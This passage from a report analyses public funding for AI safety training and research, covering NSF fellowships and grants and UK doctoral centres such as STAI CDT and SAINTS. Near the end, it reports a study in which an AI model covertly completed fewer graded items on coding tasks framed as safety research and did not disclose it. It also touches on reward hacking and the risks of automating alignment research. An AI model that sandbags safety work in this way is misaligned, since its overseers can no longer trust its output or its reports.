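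| Competition | New fellowships | In AI or machine learning | AI's share of fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,193 | no figure | no figure |
| 2023 | 2,555 | no figure | no figure |
| 2024 | 2,036 | no figure | no figure |
| 2025 | 1,500 | 88 | 5.9% |
| 2026 | 2,599 | 103 | 4.0% |
| 2027 | 1,500 expected | not yet known | not yet known |

AI's share of the programme's awards fell by about a third from 2025. The programme made 1,099 more awards, an increase of 73%, and 15 of these were in AI and machine learning. Engineering fellowships rose from 406 to 914, nearly half of the total increase, and those in the biological sciences rose from 214 to 486. Scientific American called AI and quantum science "big winners", and both received more awards than in 2025.

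The programme's annual spending does not reliably show how many students it supports. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks changes to American research funding, found that NSF committed $387 million to the programme in 2025, up from $228 million in 2024, but made 536 fewer awards. NSF had begun to set aside money for all three years of a fellowship at the start instead of one year at a time. Grant Witness expected this practice to cut the 2026 awards to about 1,100, but NSF made more than twice as many from a budget of $285 million, or about $110,000 per new fellow. That is close to the figures for 2022–2024, so NSF may have returned to funding fellowships year by year.

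The forecast of 1,500 awards for 2027 is also uncertain. An NSF spokesperson told Zhang that it matches the president's budget request and that the final number depends on Congress. The 2026 request would have paid for only about 800 awards. Muller-Parker worries that a low estimate will discourage people from applying, which would narrow the range of applicants and fields even if Congress later restores the money.

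### What AI fellows go on to study

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of AI fellows' research topics, so the share who study safety is unknown. As a rough guide, safety made up 4.5% of American AI articles in 2019–2024 and 8.3% of papers at two leading conferences in 2026. At those rates, between five and nine of the 103 fellows of 2026 would study safety. Students may be more or less likely than established researchers to work on it.

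NSF already collects most of the data it would need to find out how many of its fellows work on AI safety. Fellows report on their research every year. Universities also report whether each fellow is still studying, has graduated, has transferred or has withdrawn, but not what the fellow is researching. NSF describes structured tracking of fellows after graduation as "highly desirable". An outside researcher could start sooner, because every fellow must acknowledge the programme by name in publications. Searching safety papers from the main conferences for that acknowledgement would give a minimum number of fellows who have worked on safety. The same search across all AI papers would supply the denominator.

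### Degrees and courses for larger numbers

Governments also run programmes that teach AI to far more people than the few thousand who receive fellowships each year. China's education ministry controls which universities may open which undergraduate degrees. It approved the first 35 AI degrees in 2019, and several hundred universities have since added one. Students on these degrees commit to the field at about eighteen. The first cohort graduated in 2023, so the degrees can explain little of the rise between 2019 and 2024 in the share of Chinese AI articles that are about safety.

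The April 2025 US executive order *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* mostly concerns schools. It set up a White House task force and a national student competition, and directed departments to support teacher training and apprenticeships in AI. These measures may lead more people to choose an AI degree later, but any effect on doctoral research is many years away.

Britain has focused on people who already have a degree. In 2019 the government announced 2,500 places on master's courses in AI and data science for graduates of other subjects, with up to 1,000 scholarships for students from underrepresented groups. The scholarships select by a student's background. They make it easier for a philosopher or a biologist to learn technical skills, which could be useful for safety. But a year of introductory teaching leaves little time to specialise in research, and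 most graduates probably take ordinary data jobs. Other scholarships require graduates to work for the government afterwards, which gives the state more influence over what they do.

Whether students on these programmes learn about the alignment problem depends on their lecturers. There appears to be no national count of how many AI degrees require or offer a course on AI safety. Such a count would have to separate safety from ethics, because a degree can require a module on bias and privacy without mentioning the control of highly capable systems. The only indirect evidence so far is the survey of AI experts mentioned earlier, in which fewer than half knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. If AI lecturers are similar, many students will finish their degrees without hearing much about the problem.

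NSF requires all its fellows to receive training in the responsible conduct of research, which universities provide. NSF could ask universities to include a few hours on the risks of advanced AI for fellows in AI. This would be far cheaper than new fellowships and would reach people just as they choose a topic, although there is no evidence yet on how many would change their plans.

Second-year graduate students could apply for NSF's graduate fellowship until 2025, but NSF has excluded them since. Applicants now write their research plans after at most a few months of graduate study, so the plans depend more on what their undergraduate courses covered. NSF has also excluded science education from the 2027 competition, which removes a natural source of funding for students who want to study how universities teach AI safety.

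### Whether early steering lasts

One view is that general AI training is a necessary first step and governments needn't worry about safety at this stage. Most alignment research requires the ability to train and study neural networks, and a student who has that ability can switch to safety later. The roughly tenfold growth in safety papers at the main conferences since 2023 supports this view, because America's main graduate fellowship had no safety subfield during that time.

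The opposing view is that early labels and incentives persist. A student who wins a fellowship for AI in chemistry joins a chemistry group, publishes in chemistry journals and becomes a candidate for jobs in drug discovery. The fellowship's terms reinforce this. Fellows must enrol in a degree that matches the field in their application, and the 2025 rules required NSF's approval for a major change of scope. Moving from marine biology to alignment might need that approval, though moving from image recognition to interpretability would hardly count as a major change.

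Both views can be right, because a fellowship probably has a lasting effect on a student's choice of discipline but much less on their choice of topic within it. Prioritising AI may therefore bring more people into the field, but after that their supervisors and employers have far more influence over whether they work on safety. It also leaves fewer fellowships for other subjects. In a passage that Cummings quotes, Brennan and Muller-Parker argue that AI research itself needs people from the life sciences and the human-centred sciences.

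An invented example shows the rough sizes involved. Suppose NSF moves 100 fellowships from other sciences to AI. If 4.45% of AI fellows end up in safety, as in the model at the start, and 0.5% of the other scientists would have done so, the change adds about four safety researchers. If NSF instead gave the 100 fellowships to students with a safety topic and 70% of them stayed, it would add about 70. The actual gain would be smaller because some of those 70 would have found other funding and worked on safety anyway. Even if four-fifths of them would have, the gain would still be about 14.

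The 2025 competition could eventually help show whether fellowship money keeps students in the field for which they won it. NSF promoted some students with honourable mentions to full fellowships, but not others in the same disciplines. Researchers could compare how many in each group stayed in their field, provided they accounted for differences in how reviewers had ranked the students. Most of these students will finish their doctorates around 2030.

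## Doctoral centres created to train safety researchers

An NSF fellowship lets the student choose the research topic. Britain also funds some doctorates in subjects chosen before the students are recruited. Universities propose subjects, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) pays those with winning proposals to run Centres for Doctoral Training, and the centres recruit the students. UKRI has funded 28 such centres in AI since 2018, two of them devoted to AI safety. Those two are a good test of what a government gets when it funds doctorates specifically in safety.

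### How a centre works

A centre admits a group of students each year and trains them together. In its 2023 call, UKRI asked each centre to train five cohorts on four-year doctorates. At the University of York's centre, SAINTS, students spend much of their first six months on taught courses and teamwork, then spend more and more of their time on their own research. Companies working with the Safe and Trusted AI centre in London (STAI CDT) deliver training, supply real problems, sponsor specific projects and offer placements, according to the centre's *PhD programme*.

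A centre's theme limits what students can study, and its supervisors narrow the choice further. In London, supervisors advertised some projects in advance. Quercia (2024), in *PhD studentships on Responsible AI at King's College London*, offered one on "constitutional AI" and one on causal methods for responsible AI. Mohammad Abdulaziz offered two on formal verification but told applicants they could reshape them. Applicants to York don't need a supervisor or a research proposal, according to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT*. Those who reach the second stage write a research statement, and those who receive an offer then define a project with a supervisor. Both systems give students some freedom, but students are unlikely to end up with a topic that nobody at the centre can supervise.

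### How many centres and places

In 2018 UKRI put £100 million into 16 centres at 14 universities. Project partners added £78 million and the universities £23 million, and UKRI expected the centres to train around 1,000 students over eight years. UKRI awarded £117 million to 12 centres in a second round, which took its first students in 2024, and partners added £110 million in cash or in kind. By comparison, UKRI's current AI research strategy is worth £1.6 billion.

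Few of the centres have safety as their main subject, going by their titles:

| Main subject of the centre | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 | 1 |
| Other trustworthy AI | 1 | 2 |
| Applications such as medicine, music or farming | 7 | 6 |
| AI methods, or a mixture | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 12 |

The other trustworthy AI centres are at Bath (accountable and transparent AI), Edinburgh (responsible language processing), and Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh jointly (dependable robots). The second round has many application centres, which is unsurprising because the call was for proposals on the "applications and implications" of AI.

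If the first 16 centres divided the 1,000 students equally, each had about 62, which fits a report in Times Higher Education that each would host more than 60. The safety centre then had about 6% of the places. UKRI's announcement of the second round gives no total, but UKRI (2023), which summarises the shortlisted bids, gives planned numbers for some of them. York's safety centre planned for 60 students, Lincoln's farming centre for 60 and Edinburgh's language centre for at least 50. If the remaining centres have 50 to 60 each, York has 8% to 10% of the second-round places. Over both rounds, the two safety centres then have about 7%.

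That is roughly twice the share of British AI articles in 2019–2024 that were about safety (3.2%). But the 7% covers only these centres, and Britain also funds AI doctorates in other ways. UCL's *Project Shield*, for example, offered a doctorate on safe and aligned AI through the university's general engineering and physical sciences studentships, so a count of centres would not include it.

### Safe and Trusted AI

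King's College London and Imperial College London opened the first of the two safety centres in 2019. King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* calls a system safe "when we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour" and trusted when the average user can have confidence in it. The definition suits symbolic AI, the centre's speciality, in which systems reason with explicit statements and rules that people can read and check.

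One such method is shielding. A designer writes a rule in formal logic, such as "the robot never enters a room while someone is asleep there". The shield checks each action the learned system proposes and blocks any that could break the rule. In another method, verification, researchers try to prove that a neural network behaves correctly for every input in a given range, for example that no small change in brightness will make it misread a stop sign.

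Both methods require somebody to state the desired behaviour precisely. This is feasible for avoiding a collision but much harder for giving honest advice, which is closer to what people want from a general-purpose language model. UKRI chose the centre in 2018, before such models became the main concern of alignment researchers, and the centre's methods reflect that.

The STAI CDT website briefly describes many students' research, and 40 of these descriptions make a reasonable sample. The first cohort includes two students working on value alignment. A later group includes one student who studies safe reinforcement learning and is interested in alignment, and another who checks training data for bias. Topics in a third group range from verifying machine-learning algorithms to dividing goods fairly between selfish agents. The most recent group includes one student who studies reward hacking,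 where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and another who predicts crime in London.

| Category | Students | Typical topics |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 5 | Value alignment, reward hacking |
| Other AI safety research | 11 | Verification, safe exploration, interpretability |
| Other trustworthy AI research | 9 | Explaining decisions to users, biased data |
| Capability research | 5 | Better generalisation, combining language models with databases of facts |
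| Application research | 3 | Crime prediction, education, financial trading |
| Other, or too vague to sort | 7 | Swarms, fair division, psychology-inspired AI |

On this count, 40% of students at a centre for safe AI study AI safety, and one in eight studies alignment. Including other trustworthy AI research raises the 40% to 62.5%. Even if all seven students in the last row worked on safety, the safety share would rise only to 58%.

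Several of these judgements could go the other way. The alignment group includes a student who wants recommender systems to serve society's interests, which is quite different from overseeing highly capable AI. Projects in applied fields are also hard to classify. In STAI CDT's *Sriram Bharadwaj Rangarajan*, a student outside the sample describes stress-testing AI models for use in financial markets, which is both a safety topic and an application. The project in STAI CDT's *Maria Stoica*, also outside the sample, is easier to classify. It is about detecting unexpected behaviour in neural networks while they are in use. The sample also leaves out most of the 2020 and 2022 entrants and includes some "aligned" students, who take part in the centre but are funded from elsewhere.

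Even so, the sample shows that a centre's title is a poor guide to its output. Counting every place at this centre as a safety place would overstate *a*, the fraction of entrants who train on a safety topic, by a factor of 2.5. At the sample's proportions, the centre would account for about 25 safety students and eight alignment students among the 1,000 in the first round, plus any from the other 15 centres. UKRI spent an average of £100,000 per student in that round. At that rate, the centre's total funding would come to £250,000 per safety project, or £800,000 per alignment project.

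Supervisors' expertise probably explains much of the spread. King's and Imperial are strong in computational argumentation, which represents reasoning as arguments that support or attack one another. At least three of the 40 students use it, one for biased data, another for philosophical debates and the third for language models. They seem to have shared a method more than a safety problem. But supervisors don't dictate everything. In STAI CDT's *Francis Rhys Ward*, a student of reward learning and game theory praises supervisors for "allowing me the freedom to pursue my own technical interests".

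### The 2023 competition

In 2023, King's and Imperial bid for a second centre, to be called Safe, Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (STaR-AI). The proposal kept the symbolic methods but added machine learning and hybrids of the two, along with law, philosophy and social science. The universities argued that Britain needed people with symbolic skills because deep learning is harder to explain and analyse for safety. UKRI shortlisted the bid but did not fund it.

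UKRI didn't explain why in its announcement, but the results give no sign of a general bias against safety. Six of the 32 shortlisted bids had safety, trust, responsibility or dependability in their titles, and UKRI funded three of them, compared with nine of the other 26.

The London centre's intake had meanwhile grown from 11 students in 2020 (STAI CDT, *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its Second Cohort*, 2020) to 20 in the fifth cohort, in 2023. The centre has also taken on aligned students, and STAI CDT's *Apply Now* advertises at least four such places at King's. But Britain still has only one centre with new UKRI money for safety doctorates, as it did in 2019. Funding York in place of King's moved the training to supervisors with a different idea of safety and added few places.

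### SAINTS

The York centre, SAINTS, comes from safety engineering. In 2018 the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, set up a programme with the university on making autonomous systems safe to use. The foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts* traces the idea for SAINTS to that programme, whose staff saw a need for more people with doctorates in AI safety assurance.

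A central tool in this field is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and aircraft. AI makes them harder to write because a system may keep learning once in use. The SAINTS proposal gives the example of a cancer screening service that adapts to regional differences in care and to new medical knowledge. Its operators would need to show that it stays safe for patients through each change and doesn't build in racial or economic inequalities.

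The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* describes two research themes. The first is safety over a system's lifetime, including testing, retraining and monitoring. The second is the safety of increasingly autonomous systems, including how to achieve effective human oversight. Human oversight is part of alignment research, but most of the first theme is AI safety research outside alignment.

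The centre has over thirty partners, and their needs also influence the research. NATS runs much of Britain's air traffic control, and in the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, one of its managers explains that the company will need to assure the AI-based parts of its systems. An assurance method for air traffic control may carry over to a frontier lab, but air traffic control has clearer standards for what counts as a failure.

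People at SAINTS differ on how serious a problem loss of control over advanced AI is. Ana MacIntosh, the director of operations, says on the same page that she is "not concerned" that AI and robots will run away by themselves, and describes them as tools for which people are responsible. Laura Fearnley, a philosopher at the centre, lists misalignment among her serious concerns in the University of York's *Meet Dr Laura Fearnley* (2025). The centre's suggested reading for applicants includes two standard introductions to the technical field, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The other ten items are mostly about assurance, healthcare, law and ethics.

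York doesn't seem to have published a list of projects long enough to sort. The 60 students will not all do technical work, because SAINTS recruits from philosophy, law, sociology and health sciences as well as computing and engineering, according to University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)*. University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) advertised a place for a lawyer to study how law should adapt to AI. In University of York's *Applying for SAINTS CDT* (2024), one of the first students, whose master's degree was in applied digital health, recalls that her research interests had been evolving for two years before she found the centre. Because safety assurance is its whole subject, the centre may have a higher share of safety projects than the London centre without having more alignment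 researchers.

### Where the graduates go

Neither UKRI nor the universities appear to have published graduates' destinations by research topic, so retention at these centres is unknown. The first SAINTS students won't finish until about 2028. The London centre, STAI CDT, has had graduates since late 2023, and news items on its site describe what some of them went on to do.

Patrick Henriksen, the first to graduate, wrote a thesis on verifying, training and repairing neural networks, which is robustness research. Mackenzie Jorgensen's thesis was on reducing the negative impacts of AI in its social setting, a trustworthy AI topic. Richard Willis clearly went from a state-funded safety centre into state-funded safety research, taking a postdoctoral post on a project that tests how AI systems cooperate and is funded by Britain's AI Security Institute.

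Avinash Kori's student profile describes a method for explaining the decisions of image-recognition networks. According to STAI CDT's *Q&A*, his thesis was on human-like visual reasoning and on learning to represent a scene as separate objects, and he remains at Imperial as a postdoctoral researcher on that subject. He also still publishes on explanation. A table of destinations would list him only as an academic in AI and would not show the shift towards what looks more like capability research.

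The national Graduate Outcomes survey has the same weakness. It contacts British graduates, including those with doctorates, about 15 months after they finish, and classifies their jobs by occupation and industry. Someone who works on human oversight at a frontier lab can get the same codes as a colleague who makes training cheaper. The centres could collect better data with little effort, since each trains only about 60 students in total and SAINTS already plans to keep in touch with its students after they graduate. Asking graduates each year about their current employer and main research topic would be enough to calculate retention.

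### Four years against the forecasts

A student who started in autumn 2026 will finish in about 2030. Anyone applying now will finish later, because the University of York has closed entry for 2026 and its next competition is for 2027. The last of the five SAINTS cohorts should start in 2028 and finish in 2032, nine years after UKRI approved the money.

New doctoral students may graduate after AI can already do the job they are training for. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, known for its "AI 2027" scenario, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If the 2027 forecast is right, students who start this year could graduate three years after that AI arrives.

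One reply is that doctoral students produce research long before they graduate. STAI CDT's *Alexander Goodall, Fabrizio Russo and Madeleine Waller have papers accepted to ECAI* (2023) lists a shielding paper by a student from the 2022 cohort, accepted to a conference held about a year after he started. Students like him can contribute by 2027, though few people do their best work in their first year.

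The forecast is also uncertain. On the group's own figures, there is a 35–65% chance that AI will not overtake experts at virtually everything before 2028. The chance that it still won't have done so by 2030 must be lower, so a funder who accepts these figures should discount the value of a new doctorate heavily, but not to zero. A deliberate slowdown in AI development would reduce the discount, because its main purpose would be to give safety research time to catch up, and extra researchers would be especially useful during that time.

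It is harder to judge how much people will add once AI does most of the research. AI already does very well on well-defined problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set AI agents to reduce ten measurable failures in small models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts when choosing experiments for eight AI research tasks.

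AI models are much worse at judging safety research before anyone has results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) repeated the test with newer models, and two scored near 50% and one below it. Expert opinion is an imperfect standard because experts can share the same mistakes, but nobody has a better one for research that hasn't been done yet.

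*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, explains why this sort of judgement matters so much in alignment. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. The plan has to end in an overall estimate of the risk, and two steps towards that estimate are hard to check. Researchers can't safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes a disaster, so they must decide how much indirect tests reveal about its real behaviour. They must then combine many pieces of evidence whose errors may be related.

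A hypothetical example shows how much the second step can matter. Suppose each of five tests has a one in ten chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five pass it is one in 100,000, but if their errors all come from the same mistaken assumption, it is one in ten. Automated researchers that share training data and weights are more likely than a varied group of people to make the same mistake five times. Bowkis and colleagues add that training AI on human approval leaves behind the errors people are least likely to notice. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such errors, but in alignment research the first sign could be the release of a misaligned system.

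The argument doesn't depend on any AI trying to sabotage the work, but *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) found behaviour close to sabotage. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when a coding task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research, and it did not disclose the difference.

Human alignment researchers would therefore have plenty to do even if the forecasts are right, but this is a weaker case for starting new four-year doctorates. As automation advances, Bowkis and colleagues expect people to assess finished research and allocate resources, much as a funding body does. That work requires experience, which new graduates have least of. Their proposed remedy, better ways to train AI on tasks that people can't reliably judge, must also be ready before people hand research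 over to AI, which may happen in the next year or two.

SAINTS may be more relevant to frontier models than its focus on hospitals and aircraft suggests, because it has expertise in safety cases, which are used to decide whether a body of evidence justifies calling a system safe. Its 2024 cohort is already in its third year. UKRI could put some of that expertise to use sooner by paying for these students to spend their research placements on safety cases for frontier models. It could also let doctoral students at the other 11 centres switch to a safety topic partway through. Both changes would take months to arrange, while a new centre approved today would produce its first graduates in about 2031.

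## How much public research money is set aside for safety

Most doctoral students in AI never join a themed centre like York's. In the United States, far more of them work as research assistants on a professor's grant, and postdocs usually depend on grants too. The professor chooses the topic, writes a proposal and hires people once a funder has approved it. A student who joins a three-year project on the safe control of power grids will probably write a thesis close to that subject and look for related jobs.

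The US National Science Foundation is making fewer awards across all subjects. According to the Association of American Universities, it made about 8,650 in the 2025 fiscal year, the fewest since 1985 and 24% below the 2021–2024 average. Partway through the 2026 fiscal year it had made 2,179, compared with 3,744 at the same point a year earlier.

Governments earmark some public money for safety research, and safety researchers also get funding from general programmes, where they propose their own topics. The earmarked sums are easy to find, but measuring how much general funding goes to safety requires reading the individual grants.

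### What NSF's computing grants paid for

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* covers AI grants made in fiscal years 2018–2022 by NSF's computing directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research. The researchers searched NSF's public database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". This broad search returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of them not about AI. The researchers drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and excluded those that had little to do with AI. They assigned each remaining grant a main research direction, and sometimes a second or third.

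| Main direction of the grant | Share of AI grant money | Change over 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | about 6% | no clear trend |
| Interpretability | about 2% | no substantial growth |
| Fairness | about 2% | no clear trend |
| Privacy | from under 1% to 5% or 6% | strong growth |
| All trustworthy AI research | about 10–15% | no clear trend |

Including grants with only a partial focus on trustworthy AI raises the total to about 18%. When each grant is counted under its main direction, the other 85–90% of the money went to capability and application research. The capability category includes general resources, such as university computing clusters, that safety researchers can also use.

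The yearly figures are very uncertain. If 60 of each year's 100 sampled grants were about AI, all were the same size, and the true share for trustworthy AI was 12.5%, a single year's estimate would fall between about 4% and 21% in 19 samples out of 20. For all five years together, the range would narrow to about 9–16%. Real grants differ in size, which makes the estimates even less certain. The overall figure of 10–15% is therefore reasonable, but the sample is too small to show whether the share rose or fell.

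If privacy research gained about five percentage points and the total stayed level, the other three directions must have lost about five points combined, yet the study found no downward trend in any of them. Either the total rose a little or the other three shrank a little, and 100 grants a year are too few to tell which.

### How much of it was alignment

The study had no category for alignment. The closest was "robustness/safety", which covered making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions and resistant to hostile inputs, and identifying ways they might fail. Its example of this work is a project that trains an image-recognition model to learn useful patterns instead of coincidences in its data. Its example of interpretability work is a project that works out which features of a CV make an automated ranking system score it highly. Both projects are worthwhile, but neither is about keeping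 a highly capable system under human control.

About 8% of the money went to AI safety research in the broad sense, which includes robustness and interpretability. The share for alignment was almost certainly much smaller. The count of conference papers described earlier separated reliability and explainability from safety, and only 0.7% of papers in 2020 were classed as safety. If NSF's grants resembled the papers of the time, most of the 8% would have gone to reliability and explainability, and alignment would have received well under 1% of the money.

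There appears to be no later estimate. The share has probably risen, because general grants follow researchers' interests and safety's share of conference papers has grown so much since 2023. Topics can grow quickly within NSF's portfolio, as privacy research had already done, though the Federation of American Scientists could not identify the cause. Repeating the study would now be cheap, because NSF's award abstracts are public and a language model could classify all 1,000 or so grants a year instead of a sample of 100, with people checking some of its decisions. A new study could also add an alignment category, the most important omission from the original.

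### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) also set aside $20 million over fiscal years 2023 and 2024 for research on machine-learning systems whose safety their developers can demonstrate. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year, with up to five worth at most $800,000 over three years and up to four worth at most $1.5 million over four years. Nine awards at those maximums would total $10 million.

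Open Philanthropy, a private funder concerned with risks from advanced AI, gave $5 million towards the programme. The public contribution to the planned $20 million was therefore $15 million, or $7.5 million a year.

The call allowed for alignment research. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", a fair description of misalignment, among the failures that developers must prevent. It also mentioned reverse-engineering systems' internal logic and monitoring them for unexpected behaviour. But it excluded work on defending systems against adversaries, which ruled out much research on adversarial robustness.

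NSF also rejected proposals in which safety would improve mainly because the system became more accurate at ordinary tasks. *Safetywashing* later proposed a similar test. Reviewers will find NSF's test hard to apply when they have only a plan to judge, but it at least requires applicants to explain what their project adds beyond better performance.

Each proposal had to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how the researchers would test it. The larger projects had to include experiments on a real system. NSF would consider the programme a success if developers could show with rigorous evidence why a system was safe to use, much as engineers do in a safety case.

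Like the formal methods taught at the London centre, these requirements suit work on robots better than work on language models, and the awards reflect this. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, close to one year's planned budget:

| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems | 4 |
| Keeping learning systems within safe limits, mostly in reinforcement learning | 3 |
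| Generative AI | 2 |
| Power grids | 1 |
| Detecting data unlike the training data | 1 |

The two projects on generative AI are the closest to alignment. Researchers at Harvard are seeking mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois is developing ways to check and enforce safety constraints on AI that generates sequences such as text, partly to align it with human values. If these two grants were of average size, they totalled about $2 million.

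The programme was too small to train many people. If two-thirds of the full $20 million had paid for students and postdocs, at $100,000 a year each including overheads, it would have funded about 133 person-years of work, or 40 people for just over three years each. If the whole programme had followed the proportions in the announced awards, seven or eight of the 40 would have worked on something close to alignment.

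NSF has archived the call, whose only deadlines were in May 2023 and January 2024. In November 2023, staff expected to announce awards the following month, so three-year projects from the first round should finish around the end of 2026. Their students and postdocs are now looking for their next jobs or have recently found them. NSF could ask the project leaders where each student and postdoc went and what they now study. Even with only a few dozen people, the answers would be among the first figures on retention from an earmarked public grant.

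### The programme against all of NSF's AI spending

NSF spent more than $800 million on AI in the 2023 fiscal year, including about 500 new projects, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. One year of the safety programme was worth $10 million:

$10 million ÷ $800 million = 1.25%

Without Open Philanthropy's contribution, the share falls to 0.9%. The two projects on generative AI come to about 0.25% of a year's spending. That is a minimum for alignment, since researchers could also win money for it from NSF's general programmes.

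Sources differ on NSF's total AI spending. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its 2026 budget request, gives $636 million for 2024. AAU's *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026) gives $700 million a year for AI researchers and infrastructure. The totals may differ partly because they include different things. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, separates "core AI" from projects that involve AI but mainly concern something else in its figures for the whole federal government. $10 million is 1.6% of the first NSF total and 1.4% of the second, so the choice between them makes little difference.

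Earmarked money is a poor guide to NSF's total spending on trustworthy AI, however. The Federation of American Scientists put NSF's dedicated programmes in the area at about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of NSF's AI spending, while trustworthy AI received 10–15% of the computing directorate's AI money. The two percentages don't cover exactly the same years or parts of NSF, but at a rough estimate, four-fifths of the money for trustworthy AI came from programmes that did not require research on it.

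### American budget proposals

The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* lists AI as one of three activities that the president's 2026 request prioritised, along with quantum information science and NSF's technology directorate. NSF planned to raise its AI spending by 3% from the 2024 level while moving money away from computing:

| Part of NSF | 2024 plan, $ million | 2026 request, $ million |
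|---|---|---|
| Computing | 342.2 | 284.5 |
| Engineering | 77.8 | 83.2 |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 73.1 | 90.1 |
| Technology and partnerships | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Education | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Biology | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 12.4 | 15.0 |
| Earth sciences and polar research | 2.0 | 24.2 |
| Other | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 635.7 | 655.2 |

Computing's share of total AI spending would have fallen from 54% to 43%. Biology and the earth sciences, which mainly use AI for their own research problems, would have gained most. If robustness and interpretability still received 8% of the computing directorate's AI money, their funding would have fallen from about $27 million to $23 million, even as total AI spending rose.

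NSF's plans for 2026 list explainability and robustness among about a dozen research topics, with no amount for either. Its request for 2024 had made "the frontiers of trustworthy AI" a main aim. The new wording may not change which grants win, but reviewers and applicants read such documents for signs of what the agency wants.

The president asked for $3.9 billion for NSF in 2026, but Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The AI figures in the 2026 request are therefore a better guide to the administration's priorities than to what NSF spent. For 2027 the president has asked for about $4.0 billion.

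Another safety programme on the old model also looks less likely than it did. In September 2026, NSF's acting head announced in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) that the agency was consolidating its funding opportunities. The Federation of American Scientists had instead recommended more calls on specific problems in trustworthy AI, large enough to make up a significant part of NSF's AI budget. Broad calls let alignment researchers apply without waiting for a special programme, but their proposals then compete with proposals from the rest of computer science.

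The Federation also suggested that NSF ask every AI applicant how their project contributes to trustworthy AI, and that reviewers favour those with good answers. This would cost almost nothing and would work within broad funding calls, but applicants might learn to add a paragraph about safety to the project they already had in mind.

### Britain's £1.6 billion

UKRI published its AI strategy in February 2026. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* gives the money behind it, £1,584 million over four financial years, which is 4% of UKRI's whole budget:

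| Financial year | Government priorities, £ million | Support for companies, £ million | Total, £ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | 143 | 101 | 244 |
| 2027–28 | 254 | 109 | 363 |
| 2028–29 | 340 | 115 | 455 |
| 2029–30 | 397 | 127 | 524 |
| Four years | 1,133 | 452 | 1,584 |

The yearly figures don't add up exactly because of rounding. More than 60% of the money arrives in the last two years, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers. Some of the total is for work that UKRI will do on behalf of the science department. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* warns that this part may change.

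UKRI sets six priorities: developing AI technology, using AI in research, skills, innovation and adoption, responsible and trustworthy AI, and data and infrastructure. In the foreword, Charlotte Deane, who leads the programme, says UKRI must understand and take into account alignment, environmental impact, malicious use and regulation. Alignment does not appear by name under any of the six priorities. The nearest commitment, under responsible and trustworthy AI, is to support technical research on "assurance, safety, explainability, bias mitigation". UKRI also wants Britain to lead in explainable systems and in systems that keep a person involved in decisions, so it could fund some research on human oversight.

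The strategy gives no sum for any of its six priorities. The delivery plan that UKRI promised, for 2026–27, lists actions under each priority but no amounts. For responsible and trustworthy AI, it mentions training for small companies and work towards global standards, neither of which would train many alignment researchers. The plan does give sums for individual programmes, such as £52 million for centres that help industry adopt robots.

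In November 2026, UKRI announced more than £39 million for 20 Turing AI Fellows, 17 of whom hold fellowships for experts in other disciplines who want to use AI. Their projects include measuring neutrinos, designing proteins and reading a million handwritten wills. One fellow will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy ways of identifying very rare events, so application and safety research sometimes overlap. Another UKRI call is for projects that apply AI to problems in priority areas of science and engineering. These schemes earmark money for application research, as a safety programme would for safety research.

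Other recent funding is for AI research itself. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reports funding of more than twice the £27 million that the Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

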